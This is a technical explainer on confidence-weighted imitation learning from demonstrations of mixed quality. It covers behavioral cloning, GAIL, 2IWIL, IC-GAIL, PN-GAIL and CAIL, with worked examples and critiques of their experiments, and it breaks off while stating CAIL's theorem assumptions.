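# Confidence-weighted imitation learning from demonstrations of varying optimality

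## What a confidence weight does in imitation learning

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers use it where a behaviour is easier to show than to program, as with driving a car or tying a knot. An early success was ALVINN, a driving project at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes its neural network as simple by modern standards, with a single hidden layer of five units. The network learned to turn camera images into driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America.

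Most imitation learning methods assume that the people in the recordings perform the task well, but often they don't, or do so only some of the time. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, point out that even National Basketball Association games contain 14.3 turnovers on average. Confidence-weighted imitation learning keeps recordings of mixed quality and scores each one, or each step within it, by how likely it is to come from good behaviour. Data with higher scores then count for more in training.

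### Cloning and adversarial imitation

At any moment the system is in some state, such as a car's position and speed, and takes some action, such as turning the wheel. Together, the state and action form a state-action pair. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of these pairs from the start of a task to its end. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Researchers usually grade a policy by its return, the total reward it collects in a run, though in imitation learning the learner usually doesn't know the reward function.

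Behavioral cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: given the state, predict the action that the demonstrator took. Training minimises

$$\text{the average over recorded pairs } (s,a) \text{ of } -\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

The minus logarithm is zero when the policy gives the recorded action probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A policy that gives almost no probability to an action a demonstrator took therefore has a very large loss. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give this loss as the objective for robot policies that output probabilities; other designs replace the logarithm with a regression or diffusion loss. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, the loss is lowest when the probability of each action in each state equals the share of the time that demonstrators chose it there.

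Cloning fits single steps, and this is its best-known weakness. A small error carries the system into a state that no demonstrator visited, where the training data offer no guidance and the next error is likely to be larger. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, blame this compounding for cloning's appetite for data. Their alternative, usually shortened to GAIL, compares whole patterns of behaviour by way of the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

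$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

Here P is the probability of being in state s at time t under policy π, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later visits count less. Multiplying the occupancy measure by 1 − γ turns it into a probability distribution. Policies and valid occupancy measures correspond one to one, and dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in state s recovers the policy. So a learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's has the expert's policy.

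GAIL estimates the distance between the two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a classifier that separates the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. The objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where the two expectations are averages over the learner's pairs and over the demonstrations, D(s,a) is the discriminator's output between 0 and 1, and the last term is an optional bonus for randomness in the policy. An output near 1 means "learner". (Some later papers turn this round, so that near 1 means "expert".) Training alternates. The current policy runs in the environment and produces fresh trajectories; an update makes the discriminator better at separating them from the demonstrations; then a reinforcement learning step changes the policy, with log D as the cost of each action, so that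 its behaviour becomes harder to separate. With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a measure of difference that is zero only when they coincide.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioral cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On a 3D humanoid, cloning never got above 60% of expert performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. Cloning did better on one task, reaching with a simple arm. Cloning also needs no practice in the environment, whereas GAIL needed about as much as it had taken to train the experts on the true reward.

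### What copying a mixture produces

Neither method has any means of telling a good demonstration from a bad one. Suppose that a fraction of the pool, the expert share, comes from good behaviour and the rest does not. Following Wu and colleagues, the distribution of state-action pairs in the pool is then

$$p_{\text{pool}}(s,a) = \text{expert share}\times p_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\text{expert share})\times p_{\text{bad}}(s,a).$$

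Cloning reproduces the action frequencies of the mixed demonstrations. GAIL matches their occupancy measure, so a perfect match copies the faults too. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) note in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* that the policy implied by a mixed dataset earns the weighted average of its contributors' returns. If one trajectory in ten comes from an expert who always scores 1 and the rest come from novices who always score 0, a perfect copy of the dataset scores 0.1.

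The policy can do worse than that average. A policy trained by regression outputs one compromise action, and as Gao and colleagues note, the average of two workable grasps of a cup may be a grasp that fails. The proportions of good and bad data also vary from state to state. Someone who hesitates in front of an obstacle leaves many more records there than someone who passes it quickly, so bad demonstrators can dominate the data where the task is hard. In *AWLS*, a work on robot manipulation, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) likewise object that cloning human recordings reproduces hesitant detours as faithfully as efficient paths.

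### The weighted objective

The remedy changes one thing in the cloning loss. Each pair gets a weight w(s,a), and training minimises

$$\text{the average over the pool of } w(s,a)\times\bigl(-\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr).$$

*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) uses this as a general form that reduces to several earlier methods, depending on the choice of w. Setting w = 1 everywhere gives plain cloning. Restricting w to 0 or 1 gives hard filtering, which keeps or discards each sample. *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) does this inside GAIL.

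The new minimum is as simple as the old one. In each state, the policy gives each action its share of the total weight there instead of its share of the head count. Hong and colleagues describe this as training on data from a different, implicit policy, one that nobody ever ran. It also suggests what the weight should be. Let the confidence of a pair be the probability that it came from good behaviour, given which state and action it is. Bayes' rule then gives

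$$p_{\text{good}}(s,a) = \frac{\text{confidence}(s,a)\times p_{\text{pool}}(s,a)}{\text{expert share}}.$$

If the confidences are correct, using them as weights turns the mixed pool into the good demonstrators' distribution. The whole approach relies on this fact, and the difficulty is in getting correct confidences. Cloning doesn't require knowing the expert share, because dividing every weight by the same number doesn't move the minimum. In GAIL, the weight multiplies only the demonstration half of the objective, so its overall scale matters, and Wu and colleagues keep the division by the expert share.

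A non-negative weight can only change the proportions of the demonstrations already in the pool. If no demonstrator took the right action in some state, no choice of w will add that action to the data.

Xu and colleagues argue that a small set of certified expert data covers few states, so a policy cloned from it alone suffers from the compounding errors described above. A mediocre demonstrator may still have handled most of the task properly, and those steps show what to do in states the experts never visited. Discarding all doubtful data is simpler, though, and sometimes it is enough.

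### Ten people at a junction

In a simple example, ten people pass a junction. Four turn left, which is good, and six turn right. With one state and two actions, a policy is just a probability of turning left. Plain cloning sets this probability to 40%, which best fits the ten turns.

If every left turn has confidence 0.9 and every right turn has confidence 0.1, the four left turns have a total weight of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 and the six right turns have 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. The weighted policy then turns left with probability 3.6/4.2, about 86%, even though six of the ten people went right.

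The policy still turns right 14% of the time because a confidence of 0.1 on each right turn amounts to claiming that, on average, 0.6 of the six people who turned right were good demonstrators, and the policy weights their choice accordingly. If left is always good and right never is, the correct confidences were 1 and 0, and the cautious scores make the policy sometimes turn right when it never should. Sharpening the scores, for example by squaring them, would raise the probability of a left turn to 98%, and filtering at 0.5 would raise it to 100%. Both methods make the result depend on fewer people.

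A standard statistic measures how many. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size of n weighted samples ranges from 1, when a single sample has all the weight, to n, when the weights are equal. At the junction, the weights sum to 4.2 and their squares sum to 4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01 = 3.30, so the effective sample size is 4.2²/3.30, or about 5.3 out of 10.

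| Weighting | w for a left turn | w for a right turn | Probability of turning left | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1 | 1 | 40% | 10 |
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 5.3 |
| Confidence squared | 0.81 | 0.01 | 98% | 4.1 |
| Hard filtering | 1 | 0 | 100% | 4 |
| Confidence the wrong way round | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7% | 6.9 |

The exactly reversed scores in the last row produce the worst policy in the table, yet their effective sample size is higher than that of the correct scores because there are more bad demonstrators than good ones to spread the weight over. The statistic measures only how concentrated the weight is, not whether it is on the right samples. Tang and colleagues, who use the same ratio for weighted robot imitation, give the same caveat about their guaranteed minimum for it.

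The effective sample size has other limits. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the measure to a 1992 report by the statistician Augustine Kong on importance sampling, which weights samples from one distribution to represent another, the target. The measure is meant to give the number of samples drawn directly from the target that would produce an equally precise estimate, but the paper shows that the usual formula is derived from this definition only through a series of rough approximations. The formula also uses only the weights, so a thousand equally weighted copies of one recording have an effective sample size of a thousand. Robot data come close to this, since consecutive steps of one trajectory are often nearly identical.

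The effective sample size is still useful as a rule of thumb, and Hong and colleagues give a reason specific to mixed demonstrations. They estimate how well the implicit policy behind a set of weights would perform by taking the weighted sum of the recorded returns. Their bound on the error of that estimate loosens as the sum of the squared weights grows, and for weights that add up to 1, that sum is one divided by the effective sample size. They add that the bound fails if the weights depend on the recorded returns in a stochastic environment, because high weights then go to lucky runs as well as skilful ones. When the effective sample size is very small, a few samples have nearly all the weight and the rest of the pool has almost no effect, which is one form of weight collapse.

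### Where the confidence comes from, and what it attaches to

Nearly all methods share the weighted loss and differ mostly in how they obtain the confidence. The most direct source is people. Wu and colleagues start from human scores on a small part of the data, reasoning that judging a demonstration is easier than giving one: a basketball fan can recognise a good play without being able to make it. Ranking is easier for the judge, who only has to say which of two demonstrations is better. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*. They learn the confidence jointly with the policy and correct it through an outer loss that tracks how well the policy is doing. Xu and colleagues use a few expert demonstrations instead of labels, and train a discriminator to find similar behaviour in the mixed pool.

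Some methods derive the weights from the learner alone. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, do this within GAIL. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, weight each action by the probability that an earlier version of the policy gave it. Xu and colleagues observe that Sasaki and Yamashina's method needs good behaviour to be the majority of the data. At the junction, good behaviour is the minority, so these weights would favour turning right.

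The remaining source is a separate quality judge, often another trained model. In robotics, the judge may be a model of task progress. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for example, weights each stretch of actions by how far such a model predicts the actions advanced the task. For language models, the judge may be a second language model that grades training examples.

Methods also differ in whether they weight single steps, short chunks of actions, subtasks or entire trajectories. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) argues that weights should apply to subtasks because one demonstration can contain both correct and faulty ones. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is also a form of cloning, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or word fragment). Here the weight can apply to a single token or to the whole answer.

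Whole-trajectory weights take little effort to assign, because one judgement covers hundreds of steps, and according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) most existing approaches are about this coarse. But a successful run can contain a fumble, and the weight then promotes the fumble along with everything else. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) weights chunks instead because the outcome of a trajectory does not guarantee that each action in it was good.

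Trajectory length causes a second, less obvious problem. If a trajectory's weight multiplies the loss of every step in it, longer trajectories have more influence at the same weight. A 50-step run at weight 0.8 contributes a total weight of 40 to the loss, while a hesitant 200-step run at weight 0.4 contributes 80, twice as much despite having half the confidence.

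## Estimating confidence from a small set of scored examples

Scoring every step of every demonstration would be slow and expensive, so Wu and colleagues propose two methods that need scores for only a random subset of the steps. 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning) trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, then runs GAIL with the scores as weights. IC-GAIL (GAIL with imperfect demonstration and confidence) doesn't use this classifier. The mathematics is sound if the scores are correct probabilities, but the experiments used no human scores, and it isn't clear that people would give correct probabilities.

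### What a score measures

The pool comes from one optimal policy and any number of worse ones. Grouping the worse ones together gives the two-part mixture of good and bad behaviour from the previous section, and the expert share is the fraction that the optimal policy supplied. The confidence r(x) of a state-action pair x is the probability that the optimal policy produced it. As the previous section showed with Bayes' rule, multiplying the pool's distribution by w(x) = r(x) / expert share gives the optimal policy's distribution. The expert share equals the average confidence over the pool, so it doesn't have to be known in advance. If three pairs have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, their mean is 0.5 and their weights are 1.8, 1.2 and 0. The weights average 1, which keeps the demonstration half of GAIL's objective on the same scale as the learner's half.

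Under this definition, confidence measures how likely a pair is to have come from the good demonstrator, not how good the action is. On an empty, straight road, good and bad drivers both hold the wheel still. If a third of the data comes from the good driver, the correct confidence for this sensible action is about one third, although a person rating it from 0 to 1 would probably give it a 1.

The published version of Wu and colleagues' paper suggests two ways to collect scores. Several people could label a state-action pair as optimal or not, with the share of "optimal" votes as its confidence, or one person could rate it in steps of 0.1. On the straight road, either method would probably give a score near 1.

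### Filling in the missing scores

2IWIL's classifier has to learn confidence from a few scored pairs and many unscored ones. Let g(x) be its raw output, which should be positive for good behaviour, and let ℓ(z) be a loss that is small when z is large and positive. If someone had sorted the pool into good and bad, the classifier would minimise the usual classification risk:

$$R(g)=\text{expert share}\times\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell(g(x))]+(1-\text{expert share})\times\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell(-g(x))].$$

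Nobody has sorted it, so Wu and colleagues rewrite the risk in terms of data they do have. Bayes' rule also gives the bad distribution, as (1 − r) times the pool's distribution divided by (1 − expert share). Substituting both distributions cancels the expert share:

$$R(g)=\int p_{\text{pool}}(x)\,\bigl[r(x)\,\ell(g(x))+(1-r(x))\,\ell(-g(x))\bigr]\,dx.$$

This is an average over the pool, and the scored pairs are a random sample of the pool, so

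$$R(g)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\bigl[r\,\ell(g(x))+(1-r)\,\ell(-g(x))\bigr].$$

A pair with a score of 0.6 counts as six tenths of a good example and four tenths of a bad one. To bring in the unscored pairs, add and subtract the same quantity, b ℓ(−g(x)), where b is any number from 0 to 1:

$$R(g)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\bigl[r\,\ell(g(x))+(1-r-b)\,\ell(-g(x))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\bigl[b\,\ell(-g(x))\bigr].$$

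The last term contains no scores. Since scored and unscored pairs have the same distribution, its average can run over the unscored pairs instead:

$$R(g)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\bigl[r\,\ell(g(x))+(1-r-b)\,\ell(-g(x))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unscored}}\bigl[b\,\ell(-g(x))\bigr].$$

This is Theorem 4.1 of the paper, with its terms regrouped.

The estimate is already right on average with b = 0, but the unscored data can make it less noisy because part of the loss is then averaged over the whole pool. Wu and colleagues set b to the unscored fraction of the data, which is 0.8 in their experiments. This choice gives the lowest variance if the covariance between the two parts of the scored loss, r(ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)) and ℓ(−g), is negligible. They assume it is, because calculating it takes a lot of computation.

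The assumption looks doubtful for a good classifier. When the classifier correctly recognises a pair that is certainly good, these two parts are large and opposite in sign, so they nearly cancel. Averaging one of them over different data breaks the cancellation and adds noise. As the classifier approaches full confidence and accuracy, the paper's formula for the best b gives a value near 0, which means ignoring the unscored pairs.

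The choice of loss also matters because 2IWIL needs probabilities, not just class labels. A strictly proper loss is minimized only when the output corresponds to the true probability. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), the best output g for a pair with confidence r is log(r/(1 − r)), and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts it back to r. The squared and exponential losses are also strictly proper, but the hinge loss used in support vector machines is not. Its best output is +1 for any confidence above one half and −1 for any below, so pairs at 0.9 and 0.6 would get the same weight and the weighting would reduce to hard filtering.

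### When the risk goes below zero

With b = 0.8, the factor (1 − r − b) is negative for every pair scored above 0.2. For a pair scored 0.9, it is −0.7, so as the classifier raises its output for that pair, ℓ(−g) grows without limit and the pair's contribution to the risk falls without limit. The risk over the whole distribution can't fall this way, because raising the output on similar unscored pairs increases it. But a neural network can memorise a few scored pairs and raise its output on those alone. In early experiments, Wu and colleagues saw the estimated risk go negative and the classifier overfit.

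The remedy comes from positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier from known positives and a pool that holds both positives and negatives. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same problem in that setting. The terms containing ℓ(−g) together estimate the average of (1 − r)ℓ(−g), which can't be negative, so the fix replaces their sum with zero whenever it falls below zero. This makes the estimate slightly biased. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* (2021) notes that in the original setting the bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow, but this helps little when only a handful of pairs are scored.

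The clamp also doesn't correct an imbalance in the formula, where unscored pairs appear only in a term that pushes their scores down. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PN-GAIL* that the classifier therefore rates scored pairs too high and unscored pairs too low. They add a corresponding term that pushes the scores of unscored pairs up, and call the result balanced classification. The table shows the average error they measured in predicted confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, beside the number of pairs Wu and colleagues used.

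| Task | Scored pairs | Unscored pairs | Error, 2IWIL's classifier | Error, balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 500 | 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 1,600 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 120 | 480 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Swimmer | 5 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Hopper | 4 | 16 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

(For Hopper, Liu and colleagues list 20 scored and 80 unscored pairs.)

Some of 2IWIL's errors are very large. A third of the pairs came from the optimal policy, so correct scores would average about one third, and a classifier that always output 0 would be off by about 0.33 on average. 2IWIL's classifier did no better than this on Swimmer.

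The balanced classifier may do well because of ordinary classification on the scored pairs rather than because of balance. In their implementation, Liu and colleagues clip the combined effect of the added terms to within 0.01 of zero (0.05 on Walker2d). When the unclipped value falls outside that narrow range, the unscored pairs have no influence on training, which reduces to ordinary classification on the scored pairs, the b = 0 version of the formula. Comparing the balanced classifier with one trained on the scored pairs alone would test this, but neither paper reports that comparison.

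### What the error bound says about labels

Wu and colleagues also prove how far the trained classifier can fall short of the best one in its family. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in risk is at most

$$16L\bigl[(3-b)\,C_{\text{scored}}+b\,C_{\text{unscored}}\bigr]+4M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(8/\delta)}{2}}\left[\frac{3-b}{\sqrt{n_{\text{scored}}}}+\frac{b}{\sqrt{n_{\text{unscored}}}}\right].$$

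L is the steepest slope of the loss, and M is the largest value of the loss. The two C terms are Rademacher complexities, which measure how easily the family of classifiers can fit random labels on samples of each size. The n's are the numbers of pairs.

The number of scored pairs matters more than the number of unscored pairs. Since b is at most 1, the factor multiplying the scored terms is always at least 2, and adding unscored data cannot make those terms vanish. Halving the scored part of the last bracket takes four times as many scored pairs. On Ant, with 120 scored pairs and 480 unscored, the scored pairs account for about 85% of that bracket.

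The bound guarantees little or nothing about the actual experiments. On Hopper, with 4 scored pairs and δ = 0.05, the second half of the formula alone is about eight times M, although the gap can never exceed M. With HalfCheetah's 500 scores, that half is still about 0.74M, before adding the complexity terms. The bound also assumes independent samples, and it applies to the classifier, not directly to the policy.

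### Matching the whole pool instead

Errors in the predicted scores carry over into 2IWIL's weights, and from there into the policy. IC-GAIL avoids predicting scores at all. Instead of extracting the good behaviour from the pool and matching the learner to it, IC-GAIL adds bad behaviour to the learner's and matches the result to the whole pool. The blend is

$$p_{\text{blend}}=\text{expert share}\times p_{\text{learner}}+(1-\text{expert share})\times p_{\text{bad}}.$$

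The pool has the same form, with the optimal policy in the learner's place. The bad part is common to both, so the two distributions coincide only when the learner's occupancy measure equals the optimal policy's. Samples of bad behaviour come from the scored pairs, each with weight 1 − r. The discriminator D, whose output near 1 again means "learner", maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\log(1-D)]+\text{expert share}\times\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}[(1-r)\log D].$$

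This approach uses the unscored pairs without assigning them scores, but the scored pairs alone must then represent all the bad behaviour in the pool.

IC-GAIL works less well when the expert share is small, because the blend and the pool are then mostly the same bad data whatever the learner does. The best discriminator's output stays near one half, so the reward, −log D, is nearly constant. Suppose the optimal and bad policies produce a state-action pair equally often and the learner produces it half as often. The learner should produce it more, so its reward there should exceed the 0.69 it would get at a perfect match. The extra reward is 0.41 in 2IWIL with correct weights, but in IC-GAIL it is 0.10 at an expert share of one third and 0.013 at 5%.

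Wu and colleagues respond with a threshold that gives the learner's part of the blend a proportion of at least 0.7, even though the true expert share in their experiments is about one third. The bad part gets the remaining 0.3. They acknowledge that this biases the objective. Two thirds of the pool is bad data, so if only 0.3 of the blend is labelled bad, the learner has to supply the rest. A perfect match would require the learner's behaviour to be 48% optimal and 52% bad. Yet IC-GAIL came close to optimal on four of the five tasks, which the theory for the thresholded objective doesn't explain.

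### The experiments

The five tasks are standard in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a policy controls the joints of a simulated body. For each task, Wu and colleagues trained an optimal policy by reinforcement learning and saved two intermediate policies. The three policies each supplied the same number of pairs, and a random 20% of the pairs got scores. The team ran each experiment with five random seeds and rescaled returns so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the return of the optimal one.

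The three baselines were all forms of GAIL. One used all the pairs without scores, another used only the scored pairs but ignored their scores, and the last weighted the scored pairs by their scores. Weighting the scored pairs beat ignoring their scores on every task. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper for confidence weighting, because both baselines used the same demonstrations. The weighted baseline still didn't reach the optimal policy, and both new methods beat all three baselines by a wide margin on most tasks. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL, as its flattened reward would suggest, so 2IWIL is the better choice when practice is limited.

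Walker2d was the exception, with only small gains. Weighted GAIL on the scored pairs reached about 0.2 there, against at least 0.4 on the other tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that there was too little confidence information, but Walker2d had 400 scored pairs, a hundred times as many as Hopper, so the number of pairs alone can't explain the result unless the task is far harder. When Liu and colleagues reran the comparison on the demonstrations and scores released with 2IWIL's code, neither 2IWIL nor IC-GAIL beat plain GAIL on Walker2d. They attribute this to a relatively low average confidence in that dataset. If they are right, the scores are suspect, because the optimal policy supplied a third of the pairs on every task and correct scores should therefore average about one third on each.

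In a further test on Ant, Wu and colleagues cut the unscored data to 60% and then to 20%, and both methods performed worse. This supports using unscored demonstrations, but it doesn't show that they improve the classifier, because the methods also imitate them and removing them leaves fewer good examples to copy.

### Scores without people

Wu and colleagues scored the state-action pairs in these experiments with a classifier they had trained on the demonstrations, which they say simulates human labellers. The simulation is generous, because such a classifier can learn from data that record which policy produced each pair, and a human judge has no such record. It is also hard to see how a person would rate a single pair, which in HalfCheetah consists of 17 numbers describing the body and 6 describing the action.

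To simulate human error, the paper adds random noise to the scores on Ant, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. Both methods held up, and the paper concludes that they are robust enough for human labellers. This is a weak test because the noise averaged zero and the score enters both objectives only as a multiplier. Such errors make training less steady but leave the objectives unchanged on average.

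People's errors are unlikely to average zero, and their effect on 2IWIL's weights depends on the kind of error. If a judge halves every score, the weights stay the same because the estimated expert share halves as well. But if a judge never goes below 0.3, scores that should be 0.9, 0.6 and 0 become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The weights become 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the pair that should have been ignored counts half as much as an average one.

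Later reruns didn't use people to score the examples either. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) replaced the missing scores with the demonstrator's rescaled reward. Liu and colleagues did the same on Pendulum, a task they added, with four state-action pairs from a weaker policy for every pair from the optimal one. 2IWIL learned a poor policy there, which they attribute to the method favouring whatever is common in the pool. In their example, an action with confidence 0.2 occurs five times as often as a better one with confidence 0.8, so its total weight is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the better action.

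If those confidences were correct probabilities, there would be no problem, because the same sum would mean that the optimal policy takes the common action more often, and a policy that imitates it faithfully should too. The objection holds only when the score rates quality, so that 0.2 means a poor action however often it occurs. A rescaled reward is such a rating, and a human score probably is too. The Pendulum result is therefore better read as evidence of how 2IWIL performs when given ratings instead of probabilities. PN-GAIL, Liu and colleagues' method, treats each pair in the pool as partly a good and partly a bad example. This caps the reward for a pair at −log(1 − r), or 0.22 for a score of 0.2, no matter how common the pair is. On Pendulum, PN-GAIL closed about two thirds of the gap between random and optimal performance.

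The most direct test of human scores comes from a related method outside imitation learning. *Binary Classification from Positive-Confidence Data* (2017) showed how to train a classifier from positive examples alone, given a confidence for each. *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence* (Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama, 2020) applied the method to drowsy driving. Three experts watched the faces of drivers in a simulator and rated their sleepiness from 1 to 5 every minute, and the researchers converted the ratings into a confidence that the driver was alert. The classifier labeled every sample as alert. Shinoda and colleagues think the experts missed early signs of drowsiness, which vary between drivers, and so rated the drivers as more awake than they were.

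Their remedy raises every score to a power chosen so that the classifier's error rate on alert samples matches a rate known from elsewhere. With this correction, the classifier no longer labeled every sample as alert. On the F-measure, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, it beat a fully supervised classifier for one driver (68 against 60), but did somewhat worse for another (51 against 56) and much worse for the third (49 against 66). The failure doesn't transfer directly to 2IWIL, because the positive-confidence loss multiplies by (1 − r)/r, which is very sensitive to small scores, while 2IWIL uses r itself. Still, the people giving the scores were trained experts, and their errors were all in the same direction.

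Robotics studies have also collected human quality scores, though not as weights for 2IWIL. In *RoboCrowd* (2024), which crowdsourced robot demonstrations, annotators' quality scores agreed only loosely with the operators' ratings of themselves. Operators who rated themselves low tended to do worse, but those who rated themselves high ranged from poor to good. *CUPID* (2025) found, in simulated tasks with human quality labels, that the demonstrations people consider better do not necessarily produce the most successful policy. The robot model *π0.7* (2026) does not need to turn ratings into probabilities. During training, it receives human quality scores from 1 to 5 and labels for mistakes as extra inputs, and at run time an operator can ask for high quality and no mistakes.

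Other researchers have tried to do without manual scores. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (2022) transfers confidence from a related environment where scores are easy to get. *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates a confidence for each step without true rewards or active human supervision, and reports a 40.3% average increase in its baseline's success rate.

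A more modest change is to ask annotators how much more likely one example is to be positive than another, which is easier than scoring each example. *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference* (2023) takes this approach because personal bias leads annotators to give the same example different scores. If an annotator adds 0.2 to every score, the difference between any two scores stays the same.

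## Learning weights from a few ranked demonstrations

A ranking shows which demonstrations are better, but not how much weight each should get. Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (CAIL), a method by Zhang and colleagues, finds the weights by testing their effect on training. It gives every state-action pair its own adjustable weight, trains an imitator on the weighted data, and checks whether the imitator's learned reward function puts a few ranked demonstrations in the right order. If not, CAIL changes the weights in the direction that would reduce the errors. This is bilevel optimisation, in which an inner loss trains the imitator and an outer loss adjusts the weights.

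### The inner and outer losses

CAIL can use any imitation method whose result some outer loss can evaluate. Zhang and colleagues chose adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains an explicit reward function. With D near 1 now meaning "demonstration", the discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[-w(s,a)\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[-\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

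with the weights scaled so that they average 1. The policy learns by reinforcement learning to maximise log D − log(1 − D). (Zhang and colleagues print this as a quantity to minimise, which would drive the policy away from the demonstrations and is presumably a slip.)

The outer loss uses the ranked trajectories. Let R be the total discounted reward that the learned reward function gives a trajectory. For each pair in which the first trajectory ranks above the second, the loss is

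$$\max(0,\;R_{\text{second}}-R_{\text{first}}).$$

The loss is zero if the better trajectory totals 7 and the worse one 4, and 3 if the totals are swapped. The function is curved within 0.00001 of a tie, which makes it smooth.

This loss depends only on the learned reward, not on how well the policy performs. It also requires no margin between the two totals, so a reward of zero everywhere would have almost no outer loss. The inner loss therefore has to keep the reward informative.

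### Why a weight rises

Solving the problem exactly would mean training an imitator to completion for every change of weights. CAIL takes one gradient step at a time instead. Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ for the inner loss on sample i, μ for the model's step size and κ for the step size of the weights. Leaving out the learner's half of the inner loss, which contains no weights, the three updates are

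$$\begin{aligned}
\text{trial step:}\quad & \theta'=\theta-\mu\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\\
\text{weight step:}\quad & w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i-\kappa\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{outer}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i}\\
\text{real step:}\quad & \theta^{\text{new}}=\theta-\mu\sum_i w_i^{\text{new}}\nabla\ell_i(\theta).
\end{aligned}$$

CAIL uses the trial step only to measure how the weights would affect the outer loss. It then discards θ′ and takes the real step from the original θ with the new weights.

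In the trial step, raising wᵢ slightly moves θ′ by −μ∇ℓᵢ(θ) per unit of weight. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{outer}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i}=-\mu\,\nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta),$$

so the weight changes by

$$\kappa\,\mu\,\nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. A step that fits sample i better then also reduces the ranking errors, so the sample's weight increases. If the gradients point in opposite directions, fitting the sample makes the ranking worse, so the sample's weight decreases.

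Suppose a model has one parameter and two samples, both with weight 1. The sample gradients are 2 and −1, the outer gradient is 3, and the step sizes are μ = 0.1 and κ = 1. The first weight changes by 1 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 = +0.6 and the second by 1 × 0.1 × 3 × (−1) = −0.3. With the old weights, the parameter would have moved by −0.1 × (2 − 1) = −0.1. With the new weights of 1.6 and 0.7, it moves by −0.1 × (3.2 − 0.7) = −0.25, which is 2.5 times as far in the direction that lowers the outer loss.

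Scaling the weights to average 1 changes this slightly. If the gradient passes through the scaling, each weight's change depends on how much its sample helps relative to the average, and the two changes become +0.45 and −0.45. A sample that helps a little can then lose weight because others help more.

CAIL has many more weights than comparisons. Ten ranked trajectories give 45 comparisons, while the Reacher task described below has 10,000 state-action pairs, each with its own weight. The comparisons can't determine every weight separately. The weights can still form a sensible pattern because similar state-action pairs have similar gradients, so their weights tend to move together.

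### What the theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem states that the outer loss never rises from one iteration to the next. It assumes that the outer loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at no more than some rate L. It also assumes that the inner and outer gradients are aligned at every step:

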